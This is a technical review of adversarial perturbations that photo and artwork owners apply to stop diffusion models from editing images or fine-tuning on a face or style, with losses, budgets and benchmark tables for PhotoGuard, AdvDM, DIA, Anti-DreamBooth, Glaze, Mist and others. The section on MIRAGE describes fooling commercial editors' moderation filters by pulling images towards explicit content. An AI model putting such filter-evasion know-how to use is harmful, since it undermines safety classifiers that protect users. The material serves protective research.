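A GAN edits a photograph in one pass, but a latent diffusion model runs its denoiser perhaps 50 or 100 times between the encoder and the decoder. An attacker can target the latent code, the denoiser's prediction in a single step, or the finished picture. The computation needed depends largely on how much of the model each gradient has to pass through. The attacker here is an owner protecting a picture, and the model user is whoever edits it.

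### Pulling the latent code to a target

Salman and colleagues offer two versions of their method, PhotoGuard. The cheaper one, the encoder attack, minimises

‖E(x + δ) − z*‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where E is the encoder and z* is the code of a chosen target, such as a plain grey picture. Apart from the hard budget, this is much like the latent attack that Kos and colleagues used on small VAEs. It takes 200 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 16/255, and each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the encoder. The cost doesn't depend on how many denoising steps the model user will run, and the attacker doesn't have to guess the prompt.

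Both of PhotoGuard's published algorithms start from δ = 0, as targeted attacks can. Two public demos on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, instead start from uniform random noise across the whole budget and shrink the step size as they run. One is by the lead author, and the other is an unofficial demo based on the released code. The unofficial demo has a budget of 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, or nearly 8 levels, which is about half of what the paper used. It runs 100 steps for edits of a whole picture and 1,000 for inpainting, where the model redraws only a masked area.

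The printed algorithms also seem to contain a mistake. At every step they subtract all of δ from an image that earlier steps have already changed, so the total change could far exceed ε. The unofficial demo avoids this by clipping each value to within ε of the original.

Salman and colleagues tested PhotoGuard on 60 edits with Stable Diffusion v1.5. For each picture, they first searched for a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the clean version, then reused that seed for the perturbed version. Reusing the seed is a sensible control, but choosing one for its good result favours the attack, because almost any change to the input may spoil that result. Their comparison with random noise corrects for this, but not for a model user who gets a bad picture and tries another seed.

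The denoiser can also still follow the prompt under the encoder attack. When the user asked for two men at a wedding, the model still generated two men in wedding suits from the attacked picture, though with visible flaws.

ICLR Blogposts' *SPD Attack* reviews a variant called PCA, which targets the encoder's whole output distribution. One version minimises Σ(σᵢ² + μᵢ²), which shrinks every mean and variance towards zero. The opposite version pushes the distribution as far as possible from a standard normal. Both can start from the clean picture.

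The same article looks for a single perturbation that works on many pictures, so that owners would not each have to run the optimisation. It averages the gradient over 64 ImageNet photographs at each of 500 steps. On 36 other photographs, edited with the prompt "make it like a watercolor painting", SSIM was 0.55, compared with 0.70 for random noise. The 64 training photographs also scored 0.55, so the perturbation worked about as well on new photographs. The article does not state which perturbation budget produced these scores, and its budgets ranged from 4/255 to 40/255, which is very visible.

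### Backpropagating through the denoising steps

PhotoGuard's other version, the diffusion attack, aims at the finished picture. It minimises ‖f(x + δ) − x*‖², where f is the whole editing process and x* is a target picture, again perhaps plain grey. If the edit takes k denoising steps, the Jacobian of f is a product,

J_f = J_D · J_k · … · J₂ · J₁ · J_E,

with one factor for the decoder, one for each denoising step and one for the encoder. Backpropagation never builds these matrices. It starts with the error in the output and multiplies it by one factor at a time, from left to right. Each multiplication needs the values that the network's layers computed on the way forward, so the memory grows in proportion to k.

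Salman and colleagues ran out of memory on a graphics processor with 40 GB, and therefore backpropagated through only a few steps. The edits in their tests used 100. The gradient thus reflects a small part of what the model user will run, and the attack still did more damage than the encoder attack:

| Perturbation | SSIM | PSNR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.75 | 19.2 | 82.6 |
| Encoder attack | 0.58 | 14.9 | 130.6 |
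| Diffusion attack | 0.50 | 13.6 | 167.6 |

All three scores compare edits of perturbed pictures with edits of clean ones. The diffusion attack lowers SSIM by only 0.08 more than the encoder attack. Its main advantage may be that it makes edits follow the prompt less closely. In the wedding example the suits disappeared, and across the 60 edits the results matched their prompts less well than edits of clean pictures. But f includes a prompt, so the attacker has to choose one before knowing what the model user will ask for. Nasery and colleagues count this dependence on the prompt among the main weaknesses of earlier protective perturbations.

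*DIA* (Hong, Son et al., 2025) avoids the memory limit by storing only the latent code between denoising steps. During backpropagation, it reruns one step at a time, multiplies the error by that step's Jacobian, and discards the layer activations before moving to the previous step. Memory use therefore stays close to that of a single step, however many steps the edit takes. Each denoising step still needs a backward pass, and now also needs an additional forward pass.

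### Raising the denoising loss

AdvDM, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids running the edit at all. It attacks the loss that the denoiser was trained to reduce. Write z = E(x + δ) for the code of the perturbed picture. Adding the noise of t steps at once gives

zₜ = aₜz + bₜn,

where n is Gaussian noise, aₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows, and bₜ rises from 0 towards 1. The denoiser sees zₜ and returns n̂, its estimate of n. AdvDM maximises the average of

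‖n̂(zₜ, t) − n‖²

over random timesteps t and random noise n. In each iteration the attacker draws a t and an n, and backpropagates through one call of the denoiser and through the encoder. This costs more than an encoder attack and much less than backpropagating through an edit.

The gradient is therefore random even for a fixed perturbation. A random start adds randomness only once, at the beginning, and an ordinary PGD run is deterministic after that. In AdvDM, the objective changes at every step, and a step that raises the loss for one t and n may lower it for others.

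A small calculation shows how much averaging the gradient over several draws can matter. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is normally distributed across draws, with a mean one tenth of its standard deviation. One draw then has the right sign 54% of the time, and the average of 16 draws has the right sign 66% of the time. With a budget of 16 levels and steps of 2, the pixel value keeps moving between its limits. In the long run, it is on average about 7 levels from the original in the right direction with one draw per step, and about 14 levels with 16 draws averaged per step.

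Taking smaller steps has much the same effect as averaging gradients within each step. With one draw per step and steps of half a level, the value ends up about 13 levels in the right direction on average. With either method, moving from the clean value to the limit takes about 400 gradients. A short attack with large steps and single draws wastes many of its gradients.

A random start would soon have little effect on the same pixel. When the gradient signs are nearly random, 64 steps of 2 levels move a value by about 16 levels, which is the whole budget. Extra gradients therefore seem more useful for averaging than for new starts, unless the averaged loss has several well-separated peaks. An attacker who uses restarts should score every finished perturbation on the same set of timesteps and noises, preferably a large one. Otherwise, the highest-scoring run may just be the one with the easiest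 final draw of timesteps and noises.

### The score-distillation shortcut

The expensive part of an AdvDM step is the backward pass through the denoiser. By the chain rule, the gradient for one draw is

2aₜ · J_Eᵀ · J_nᵀ · (n̂ − n),

where J_n is the Jacobian of the denoiser. Score distillation leaves that factor out and uses

w(t) · J_Eᵀ · (n̂ − n),

with a weight w(t) that depends on the timestep. The attacker still runs the denoiser forwards to obtain n̂, but doesn't have to store its layer values or backpropagate through it. ICLR Blogposts add a second reason for the omission, which is that the denoiser's gradients behave badly when there is little noise. The result is no longer the true gradient of the denoising loss, so a step along it might not raise the loss.

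The attack built on this shortcut, SDS, has another surprising feature. It minimises the denoising loss, and this too can disrupt an edit, although it should make the picture easier for the model to handle. The algebra suggests why. From zₜ and n̂, the model's best guess at the clean code is

ẑ = (zₜ − bₜn̂)/aₜ = z + (bₜ/aₜ)(n − n̂).

The difference n̂ − n therefore points from the model's estimate ẑ towards the actual code z. A shortcut step that lowers the loss pushes z towards ẑ, and one that raises the loss pushes z away from ẑ.

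When there is a lot of noise, many pictures could lie underneath it, and ẑ is roughly their average, which is blurry. Minimising the loss therefore removes details that distinguish this picture from similar ones, which leaves the edit less of the original to preserve. Maximising the loss adds patterns that the denoiser predicts poorly. This would also explain why, according to ICLR Blogposts, minimising gives more natural perturbations. But an edit that has lost some detail may still succeed, since a forger may accept a slightly smooth picture.

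### Following a deterministic inversion

Many editing methods use DDIM inversion instead of adding random noise to the user's picture. DDIM inversion runs the denoising process in reverse to find the particular noise from which the model would regenerate the picture. The model then denoises from there with a changed prompt. Neither direction involves new randomness, so every run follows the same path, and a small early error can grow from step to step.

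Hong and colleagues attack this path directly. If z_T is the noise that the inversion finds for the code z, their two main losses are:

- DIA-PT maximises ‖z_T − z‖², the distance that the code travels during the inversion.
- DIA-R denoises from z_T without any edit and maximises the distance between this reconstruction and the original.

Both attacks can start from the clean picture, as the PGD formula in the paper does, because the code always moves some distance and DDIM inversion never reconstructs a picture perfectly.

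Hong and colleagues used ε = 0.05 and 20 attack steps, with 10 denoising steps in each direction. They tested on PIE-Bench, a set of 700 pictures with editing instructions, using Stable Diffusion v1.4 and nine combinations of an inversion method and an editing method. The main score is the CLIP similarity between the edited picture and the prompt, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The last column measures how much the edit changed the picture's structure, averaged over the nine combinations, and a higher score there means a stronger attack. P2P is Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that controls which parts of the picture respond to which words. PID is another attack on the encoder.

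| Attack | Plain DDIM edit | DDIM inversion with P2P | Negative-prompt inversion with P2P | Average of all nine | Change in structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 25.9 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 0.025 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 24.6 | 25.9 | 21.7 | 23.8 | 0.077 |
| PID | 21.2 | 26.0 | 23.2 | 24.3 | 0.063 |
| AdvDM | 24.5 | 26.2 | 19.0 | 22.8 | 0.094 |
| SDS | 24.2 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 23.1 | 0.069 |
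| DIA-PT | 23.5 | 26.0 | 17.5 | 21.4 | 0.106 |
| DIA-R | 23.5 | 26.0 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 0.125 |

DIA-R has the best average, although PID clearly beats it on the plain DDIM edit. SDS, which minimises the denoising loss, lowers the average almost as much as AdvDM, which maximises that loss, but SDS changes the structure less.

The attacks in this comparison used different amounts of computation. DIA-PT backpropagates through 10 denoising steps in each of its 20 iterations, for a total of 200 backward passes through the denoiser, and DIA-R needs 400. AdvDM ran for 60 iterations, which means 60 passes if it drew one timestep in each. AdvDM's gradient is noisy, so more draws might have narrowed the gap. PhotoGuard also ran for only 60 steps, compared with 200 in its own paper.

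None of the attacks lowers the score when P2P is used after ordinary DDIM inversion. Hong and colleagues explain that this combination edits so aggressively that it fails to preserve even clean pictures. The model user therefore gets what the prompt asked for with or without an attack, though the result may no longer show the person in the photograph. It is hard to tell whether the attacks succeeded for the owner without looking at the faces.

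A third loss, DIA-MT, compares z_T with a copy of z scaled down almost to zero, which isolates the denoiser's contribution to the path. It changed the structure by 0.051, about half as much as DIA-PT, probably because its gradient mostly makes z_T larger, whereas DIA-PT's gradient also pushes z_T away from the picture's own code.

A model user can weaken all these attacks by taking more denoising steps. Hong and colleagues tried 20, 50 and 1,000 steps, and the protection fell considerably as the number rose, though their own two attacks remained the strongest. They suggest that with many small steps, each disturbed step matters less, so the model can better correct the disturbance.

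### Diffusion models without an encoder

Some diffusion models add and remove noise directly on the pixels, so an attacker cannot target a latent code, which many researchers regard as the weakest part of a latent diffusion model. Xue and Chen (2024) attacked these pixel-space models with pixel perturbations and concluded that the models are robust. Shih, Peng and colleagues (2024) reply in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier* that earlier attacks used the wrong loss.

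The disputed edit is SDEdit, which adds noise to the user's picture up to some timestep and then denoises it. A rough calculation supports Xue and Chen. On a scale from −1 to 1, a budget of 16/255 lets each pixel value move by about 0.125. If the image and noise coefficients, aₜ and bₜ, are equal, both are about 0.71. The perturbation then shrinks to at most 0.09 per value, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, about eight times as large. In a latent model, the encoder can turn the same perturbation into a large change in the code before the model adds any noise. In a pixel-space model, a coordinated pattern over many pixels can still affect the denoiser, but there is no encoder to amplify it.

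Shih and colleagues look for that amplification inside the denoiser. Their attack, AtkPDM, adds noise to the clean and the perturbed picture at a random timestep, runs the denoiser on both, and takes the features from its middle block, where the network holds its most compressed description of the picture. It then maximises the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of features. If both sets are roughly normal, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the square of this distance is

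‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Although the reference is the clean picture's own features, the attack could start at δ = 0, because Shih and colleagues draw separate noise for the two pictures.

AtkPDM departs from strict PGD by replacing the ℓ∞ box with a fidelity loss, which limits how different the perturbed image may look. It alternates between updating the image with this loss and with the attack loss. The full version also uses a VAE unrelated to the attacked model. It changes the image's latent code in that VAE and decodes the result, so the perturbation follows the image's shapes and textures and looks less like noise. Shih and colleagues report that AtkPDM disrupts SDEdit on pixel-space models more than attacks based on the denoising loss or on PGD do, and that it transfers to some extent to models the attacker cannot access.

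Both sides could be right, because Xue and Chen's conclusion concerns small changes to pixels, while a limit on visible difference may allow much larger changes to individual pixels if they blend in. To settle whether pixel-space models are robust or merely harder to attack, researchers would have to run an attack with Shih and colleagues' feature loss under the same ℓ∞ budget at which the earlier attacks failed. If it still worked, the loss would explain Shih and colleagues' success, and if it failed, the looser limit would. An image's owner may not care much which explanation is correct, as long as the protected picture looks acceptable. We can learn little about pixel-space models from encoder attacks, and the failure of attacks with the denoising loss doesn't prove these models safe from other attacks.

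### Newer and commercial editors

Many current open-weight editors, including the Flux family, replace the older denoiser with a transformer and train it by flow matching. The noisy code is then a straight mixture, zₜ = (1 − t)z + tn with t between 0 and 1, and the network predicts the direction n − z. The training loss becomes

‖v̂(zₜ, t) − (n − z)‖²,

where v̂ is the prediction. An attacker with the weights can maximise this loss as in AdvDM, and can still attack the encoder or the finished picture. Nothing in the mathematics protects these models. Nasery and colleagues show pictures that protective perturbations spoil on FLUX.2 Klein, a small editor from this family, when the attacker computed the perturbation on that same model. Abdel Magid and colleagues also succeeded with Flux Kontext, by making it return a copy of its input. Autoregressive image models, which generate a picture token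 by token, often start from a discrete tokeniser of the kind that Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked.

The failures occur when the user runs a different model from the one attacked. Salman and colleagues warned that their perturbations might not work on future models, and Hong and colleagues list poor transfer between models as a limitation of their own attacks and of the field. TDAE, which smooths the loss around the perturbed picture to improve transfer, transferred only weakly from InstructPix2Pix, an older editor, to Stable Diffusion 3.

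Nasery and colleagues ran a harder test in June 2026. They computed perturbations on FLUX.2 Klein with a budget of 16/255, using both versions of PhotoGuard, TDAE, and BlurGuard, which shapes the perturbation's spectrum so that it survives processing. They sent the perturbed pictures to GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine at resolutions of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Some pictures came from a general editing benchmark, which supplied its own instructions. The others came from a collection of photographs of people, and the instruction was to put the person inside an office.

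None of the four methods gave useful protection on any of the three services. The editors returned high-quality pictures, though some didn't follow the instruction. A Gemini model judging the results counted these as successes for the perturbation. Editors sometimes fail to follow instructions on unprotected pictures too, so even the few successes may not be due to the attack.

The reason for the failure is harder to establish. Commercial editors may differ from FLUX.2 Klein in their encoder, architecture, training data and the way they resize an uploaded picture, and the companies don't disclose enough to tell which of these differences matter. A single small surrogate is also a weak basis for transfer. The test therefore doesn't show that attacks on the generator can never work on commercial editors.

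The moderation filter that MIRAGE attacks instead is secret as well, but Nasery and colleagues expect it to resemble public networks that relate pictures to concepts. MIRAGE therefore maximises

Σᵢ φᵢ(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255,

where φᵢ is the average cosine similarity, according to public network i, between the perturbed picture and a small set of sexually explicit pictures and texts. The main experiments use eight such networks. The attack runs for 5,000 steps, which the paper describes as "PGD" with "iterated FGSM", and this leaves open whether it starts at random. It has no need to, because the objective is a fixed target.

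As in AdvDM, MIRAGE's gradient varies from step to step. At each step, the attack blurs, crops, resizes, flips or compresses the picture at random. To save memory, it computes new gradients for only some of the networks. For the others, it extrapolates from the last two gradients it computed. It also scores random patches at full resolution, because the public networks only accept small images and shrinking the picture makes the gradient too coarse. With a budget of 8/255, the patches raised Grok's refusal rate from 17% to 75%.

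At 16/255, the three services refused to edit more than 88% of the pictures, whatever the instruction, and GPT-Image refused nearly all of them. These rates may not last, since results on Grok changed noticeably between early and mid-June, presumably because xAI altered its filter. A drawback for the owner is that other filters, such as those of social networks, might flag a harmless family photograph as pornography.

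MIRAGE gives little protection against someone who runs an editing model on their own computer, where there is no moderation filter to trigger. Nasery and colleagues suggest adding a PhotoGuard-style loss when the image's owner knows which model that person uses, and they describe their first results as promising.

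## Attacks that spoil fine-tuning on a person or style

In personalisation, the model's user fine-tunes its weights on a few pictures of one face or one artist's work, whereas image editing leaves the weights fixed. The attacker is the owner of the pictures, who perturbs them before posting and does not control the training that follows.

Most of these attacks target DreamBooth, which needs about three to five pictures of a person. It pairs them with a prompt containing a rare word, such as "a photo of sks person", and trains the denoiser until the word stands for that person. A second loss term trains the model on pictures of people that it generated before fine-tuning, so that it can still generate other people. Two other methods take less compute and train fewer parameters. LoRA trains only a small low-rank correction to the weights, and textual inversion keeps the network fixed and learns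 only the vector for the new word.

### A problem on two levels

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, write the attacker's problem for clean pictures x₁ to xₙ as

choose δ₁, …, δₙ to maximise Σ L(θ\*, xᵢ), with every ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε,
where θ\* minimises Σ L_DB(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ).

Here θ is the model's weights, L is the denoising loss that AdvDM maximises, and L_DB is DreamBooth's training loss. The second line describes the user training the model on the perturbed pictures. The first line gives the attacker's goal, which is to make the trained model reconstruct the clean pictures badly.

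The perturbations don't appear in the first loss at all. They affect it only through θ\*, so an exact gradient would have to follow their influence through every training step,

θⱼ₊₁ = θⱼ − β∇L_DB(θⱼ, x + δ),

where β is the learning rate. DreamBooth takes about 1,000 such steps, and Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *MetaCloak*, point out that backpropagating through all of them would exceed the memory of most machines.

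An attacker can skip the second line and raise the loss for the public weights, as AdvDM does. But training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those same pictures. The attack succeeds only if the model learns something from them that is wrong for clean pictures, for instance that the perturbation is part of the person's face.

### Anti-DreamBooth's alternating scheme

Le and colleagues approximate the two-level problem by training a surrogate model alongside the perturbations. The attacker needs some clean reference pictures of the person as well as the pictures to protect (four of each in the tests). The surrogate starts from the public weights, and each round has three steps:

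1. Copy the surrogate and fine-tune the copy briefly on the clean reference pictures.
2. Hold the copy's weights fixed and take PGD steps on the pictures to protect, raising the copy's denoising loss on them.
3. Discard the copy and fine-tune the surrogate itself briefly on the newly perturbed pictures.

The attacker discards the copy each time, so the surrogate trains only on perturbed pictures, as the model user's model will. However, the attack does not pass gradients through the training. Step 2 also raises the loss on the perturbed pictures, while the original problem is about the loss on the clean ones.

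A simpler version fully fine-tunes one surrogate on the clean reference pictures and then attacks it without further training. Le and colleagues tested both versions on 50 people from each of the face collections VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ. The table shows how often a detector found no face in the generated pictures, and how closely the detected faces matched the real person, as measured by ArcFace.

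| Collection | Attack | No face found | Similarity to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | None | 7% | 0.63 |
| VGGFace2 | Fixed surrogate | 56% | 0.33 |
| VGGFace2 | Alternating | 63% | 0.33 |
| CelebA-HQ | None | 10% | 0.68 |
| CelebA-HQ | Fixed surrogate | 34% | 0.48 |
| CelebA-HQ | Alternating | 31% | 0.50 |

The alternating scheme did better on VGGFace2, but on CelebA-HQ the fixed surrogate did slightly better on both measures. Le and colleagues still conclude that the alternating scheme is better. In a separate study, 40 people looked at six generated pictures per model, and the average number they judged of good quality fell from 4.72 to 0.42 under the alternating attack.

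The budget was 0.05, probably on a scale from −1 to 1, where it equals a little over 6 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would equal nearly 13. The reported PSNR of 34.6 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of just under 5 levels, which is plausible for the smaller limit but low for the larger one.

### Glaze and Mist: targets for the encoder

Glaze doesn't simulate the training. It first uses a style-transfer model to repaint the artist's picture x in another style T, for example as an oil painting by Van Gogh. It then minimises

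‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + c · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0),

where Ω(x, T) is the repainted picture, Φ is a feature extractor such as Stable Diffusion's, p is the budget and c sets the penalty for exceeding it. The two pictures have the same content, so most of the difference between their features should come from style, and the perturbation doesn't waste its budget on moving objects around. *Glaze* (2023) recommends using the same T for all of an artist's work, so that the perturbations don't pull the model in different directions.

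Its main test fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 3,000 steps on the work of 4 current and 195 historical artists. Of the artists who judged the results, fewer than 5% said the imitation had failed when the work was unprotected, and over 93% said so at p = 0.05. More than 92% of the 1,156 artists surveyed would post a picture perturbed this much, and about a third would accept p = 0.2, which is plainly visible. For comparison, Le and colleagues measured an LPIPS of 0.21 for their default attack on faces.

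Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combine AdvDM's loss with an encoder target. They maximise the average of

w · ‖n̂ − n‖² − ‖E(y) − E(x + δ)‖

over random timesteps and noise, where y is a target picture (by default a dense pattern of the word "MIST") and w is a weight. The case for the second term is that fine-tuning usually leaves the encoder E unchanged, so damage to the latent code survives while the denoiser's weights move. Their results on Van Gogh's paintings partly bear this out. The figures are FID scores between generated and original pictures, and higher means a stronger attack.

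| Loss | Textual inversion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 238 | 274 |
| Encoder target only | 419 | 393 |
| Both, w = 1,000 | 454 | 429 |
| Both, w = 10,000 (default) | 371 | 445 |
| Denoising loss only | 466 | 376 |

The denoising loss works best when the model's weights stay fixed, as in textual inversion, and becomes less effective relative to the encoder target when DreamBooth changes them. The default loss weight gives the strongest attack on DreamBooth but the weakest on textual inversion, and a tenth of that weight does well on both. Each score comes from only 50 generated pictures of one painter's work, so the best loss weight may well differ in other settings.

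The choice of target image y matters about as much. Against DreamBooth, the encoder attack scored 326 with a black image as the target and 498 with a photograph of a building. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that Mist leaves more visible traces than Glaze, especially in its stronger settings.

### SimAC and MetaCloak: better timesteps and more surrogates

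Anti-DreamBooth draws its timesteps at random. *SimAC* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) found that the gradient with respect to the picture is close to zero, and sometimes exactly zero, at large timesteps, where the latent code is nearly all noise. The paper attributes this to the denoiser working on coarse structure at these timesteps, while a faint perturbation mostly changes fine detail. A simpler cause may also contribute, since the gradient contains the factor aₜ, the share of the picture left in the noisy code, which is small at large timesteps.

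A sign step has the same length however small the gradient is, so a small gradient alone doesn't waste it. The step is wasted if the gradient is exactly zero, or if its signs are largely unrelated to the timesteps at which the picture can affect the model.

SimAC therefore searches for useful timesteps before the main attack. In each round, it draws five timesteps, computes the gradient at each, and removes the 40 timesteps around the one with the smallest total gradient. It also takes a sign step at the timestep with the largest total gradient. The search ends when 100 timesteps remain or after 50 rounds. Starting from the usual 1,000 timesteps, it takes at least 23 rounds, or 115 gradients.

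SimAC adds a second loss, the squared distance between the clean and perturbed pictures' features in three late layers of the denoiser. With the same noise for both pictures, this loss alone would have no gradient at the clean picture, but the denoising loss moves the attack away from that point.

Wang and colleagues added SimAC to Anti-DreamBooth and tested it on CelebA-HQ. For the prompt "a photo of sks person looking at the mirror", the share of pictures with no detectable face rose from 43% to 92%, and the similarity of the remaining faces to the person fell from 0.22 to 0.12. For the prompt used in training, the share rose from 77% to 87%, and the remaining faces were slightly more similar to the person (0.31 against 0.28). Anti-DreamBooth alone reached 77% in this test but 31% in the original paper by Le and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' larger budget of 16/255 probably accounts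 for most of the difference, because Le and colleagues got 73% when they doubled theirs.

MetaCloak trains its surrogate model on perturbed pictures. Liu and colleagues object that Anti-DreamBooth trains its surrogate on clean pictures, although the model user will have only perturbed ones. They train the surrogate on the current perturbed pictures for K steps, use the resulting weights to take a sign step on the pictures, and then train the surrogate briefly on the updated pictures. This shows the attacker how the current perturbation will affect a model partway through training.

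A perturbation tuned to one training run may not work on another, so MetaCloak uses a pool of surrogate models at different stages of training. It also applies random changes to the pictures, such as blurring and cropping, because the person fine-tuning the model may process them before training. This is a form of expectation over transformation.

### Steering the model to a chosen result

All these attacks on faces try to ruin the output. Le and colleagues also tried to pull the model towards another person's picture, but on VGGFace2 similarity to the real person fell only from 0.63 to 0.57. Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory*, attribute such failures to perturbations that suit one state of the model and lose their effect as training continues. They instead match a whole sequence of states.

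The attacker first fine-tunes a model on pictures of the target person and saves its weights after every step. Write Wᵢ for the weights after step i. The attacker then picks a random i, starts from Wᵢ, and trains for k = 8 steps on the perturbed pictures of the person to protect, which gives weights V. The loss is

‖V − Wᵢ₊ₖ‖² / ‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − Wᵢ‖².

The loss is 0 if training on the perturbed pictures has the same effect as training on the target pictures, and 1 if it leaves the weights unchanged. Unlike Anti-DreamBooth, the attack backpropagates through the eight training steps to the pixels. LoRA keeps memory use manageable, since each saved state of its weights takes up only about 3 MB.

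Lee and colleagues used 12 pictures of each person, at 256 by 256 pixels, and compared their attack with the targeted versions of three others. ACE is a later attack by a group that includes both of Mist's authors.

| Attack | Similarity to the protected person | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 0.042 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, targeted | 0.226 | 0.147 |
| Mist, encoder target | 0.368 | 0.108 |
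| ACE | 0.405 | 0.177 |
| Trajectory matching | 0.202 | 0.393 |

A model trained on someone's unprotected pictures scores about 0.54 for that person, so 0.393 is a fairly strong likeness of the target. The detector found a face in every generated picture. The comparison puts Mist and ACE at a disadvantage because their usual target is a chaotic pattern, not a face. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some results blend the two people.

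An owner can check that the protection worked by looking for the target in the output. But if the target is another real person, the forgery harms them instead, so the target should be an invented person or someone who has agreed to it.

### Budgets, steps and starting points

| Attack | Budget | Steps on the pictures | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth, fixed surrogate | 0.05 | 100 | 0.005 |
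| Anti-DreamBooth, alternating | 0.05 | 50 | 0.005 |
| Glaze | LPIPS of 0.05 | 500 | Set by Adam |
| Mist | 17/255 | 100 | 1/255 |
| SimAC with Anti-DreamBooth | 16/255 | Search, then 50 rounds of 9 | 0.005 |
| Trajectory matching | 12.75/255 | 2,000 iterations, with 6 PGD steps | 0.001 |

Lee and colleagues also write their budget as 0.05, but on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is about twice the budget Le and colleagues seem to have used.

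Anti-DreamBooth, SimAC and MetaCloak start from the clean pictures, although their papers call the update PGD. Neither Liang and Wu nor Lee and colleagues give a starting point. None of the attacks in this section needs a random start, because each loss has a usable gradient at the clean picture. In attacks that use a surrogate, training it also changes the objective as the attack runs, much as the random timesteps do in AdvDM.

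### Eight protections under the same conditions

*Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, 2025) compares eight attacks under the same budgets and DreamBooth training. The attacks perturbed four pictures for each of 50 people from VGGFace2 and 50 artists from WikiArt. Every attack used steps of 1/255 and otherwise kept its published settings.

The table gives their results for faces at the smallest and largest budgets. A higher LPIPS means a more visible perturbation, and a higher FID means a stronger attack. Training on clean pictures gave an FID of 200.

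| Attack | LPIPS, 4/255 | LPIPS, 16/255 | FID, 4/255 | FID, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.080 | 0.430 | 270 | 403 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, fixed | 0.120 | 0.412 | 280 | 362 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, alternating | 0.121 | 0.463 | 289 | 417 |
| MetaCloak | 0.064 | 0.444 | 275 | 449 |
| Mist | 0.067 | 0.430 | 285 | 439 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.068 | 0.433 | 266 | 422 |
| SDS | 0.071 | 0.447 | 277 | 443 |
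| SimAC | 0.089 | 0.389 | 324 | 393 |

SimAC does the most damage at 4/255 and MetaCloak at 16/255. In Ye and colleagues' figures, MetaCloak is the hardest to see at low budgets, although they conclude that SimAC is. MetaCloak is harder to see partly because it uses less of its budget. At 4/255, its PSNR corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2.2 levels, compared with 3.1 for the alternating attack.

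The study also compares attacks that simulate the training, using a surrogate model, with attacks that don't. AdvDM, Mist, PhotoGuard and SDS train no surrogate, but their average FID over all budgets is slightly higher, at 365 on faces and 402 on paintings, against 357 and 394 for the four attacks that do. The attacks with surrogates do better on a CLIP-based score of how well the pictures match their prompts, lowering it from 0.27 to between −0.31 and −0.41. PhotoGuard, Mist and SDS lower it only to between −0.11 and −0.16, though AdvDM reaches −0.32.

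So the ranking depends on the score, and some scores are unreliable. A lower BRISQUE value normally means a better picture, yet models trained on pictures from the fixed-surrogate attack scored −3.2 and models trained on clean pictures scored 9.8. Ye and colleagues also ran no control with random noise and didn't measure whether the generated face still looked like the same person, which most owners would want to know.

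### What weakens protection before any cleaning

Perturbations can remain almost as effective when the base model changes, at least between versions of Stable Diffusion. When Le and colleagues computed perturbations on version 1.4 and the model user trained version 2.1, no face was detectable in 62% of pictures, compared with 63% when the versions matched.

Wang and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction, from version 2.1 to 1.4, and for the prompt "a dslr portrait of sks person" the share dropped from 97% to 21%. The drop may reflect how hard version 1.4 is to disrupt with this prompt rather than a failure to transfer, since Le and colleagues got only 6% on CelebA-HQ with the same prompt when the attack and the fine-tuning both used 1.4. Neither test is much evidence about newer families such as Flux.

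The fine-tuning method can matter more. Custom Diffusion trains only a small part of the denoiser, and Anti-DreamBooth left a detectable face in 94% of its pictures, with a similarity of 0.60. Adding SimAC lowered similarity to 0.27 for the training prompt, but only to 0.45 for the portrait prompt. Even a different rare word has an effect. When the model user trained with "t@t" instead of "sks", the share of pictures with no detectable face under SimAC fell from 92% to 31% for the mirror prompt.

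Some DreamBooth users also train the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers for the denoiser. This gives the model more weights for fitting the pictures, and a surrogate with a frozen text encoder would not account for the change. Le and colleagues trained the text encoder and their attack still worked, while Lee and colleagues kept it frozen throughout. Liang and Wu trained it together with the denoiser, so the weaker result for their denoising loss under DreamBooth could come from either network. Finding out which would require running the same attack with the text encoder frozen and then trained.

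Clean pictures are a more certain problem. Le and colleagues kept the training set at four pictures from VGGFace2 and replaced the perturbed ones one at a time:

| Perturbed | Clean | No face found | Similarity to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 29% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 3 | 8% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 4 | 7% | 0.63 |

The paper describes the protection as still effective with two clean pictures, but two thirds of the drop in similarity is already gone at that point. With three clean pictures, the drop has almost disappeared.

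*Glaze* reports a much better result for paintings. 87% of the judges considered the protection successful even when only a quarter of an artist's training pictures were protected. Style may be easier to spoil than identity, since a blend of two styles fails as an imitation and Glaze pulls every protected picture towards the same target. The evaluation also differed, because the judges rated style by eye rather than measuring a face.

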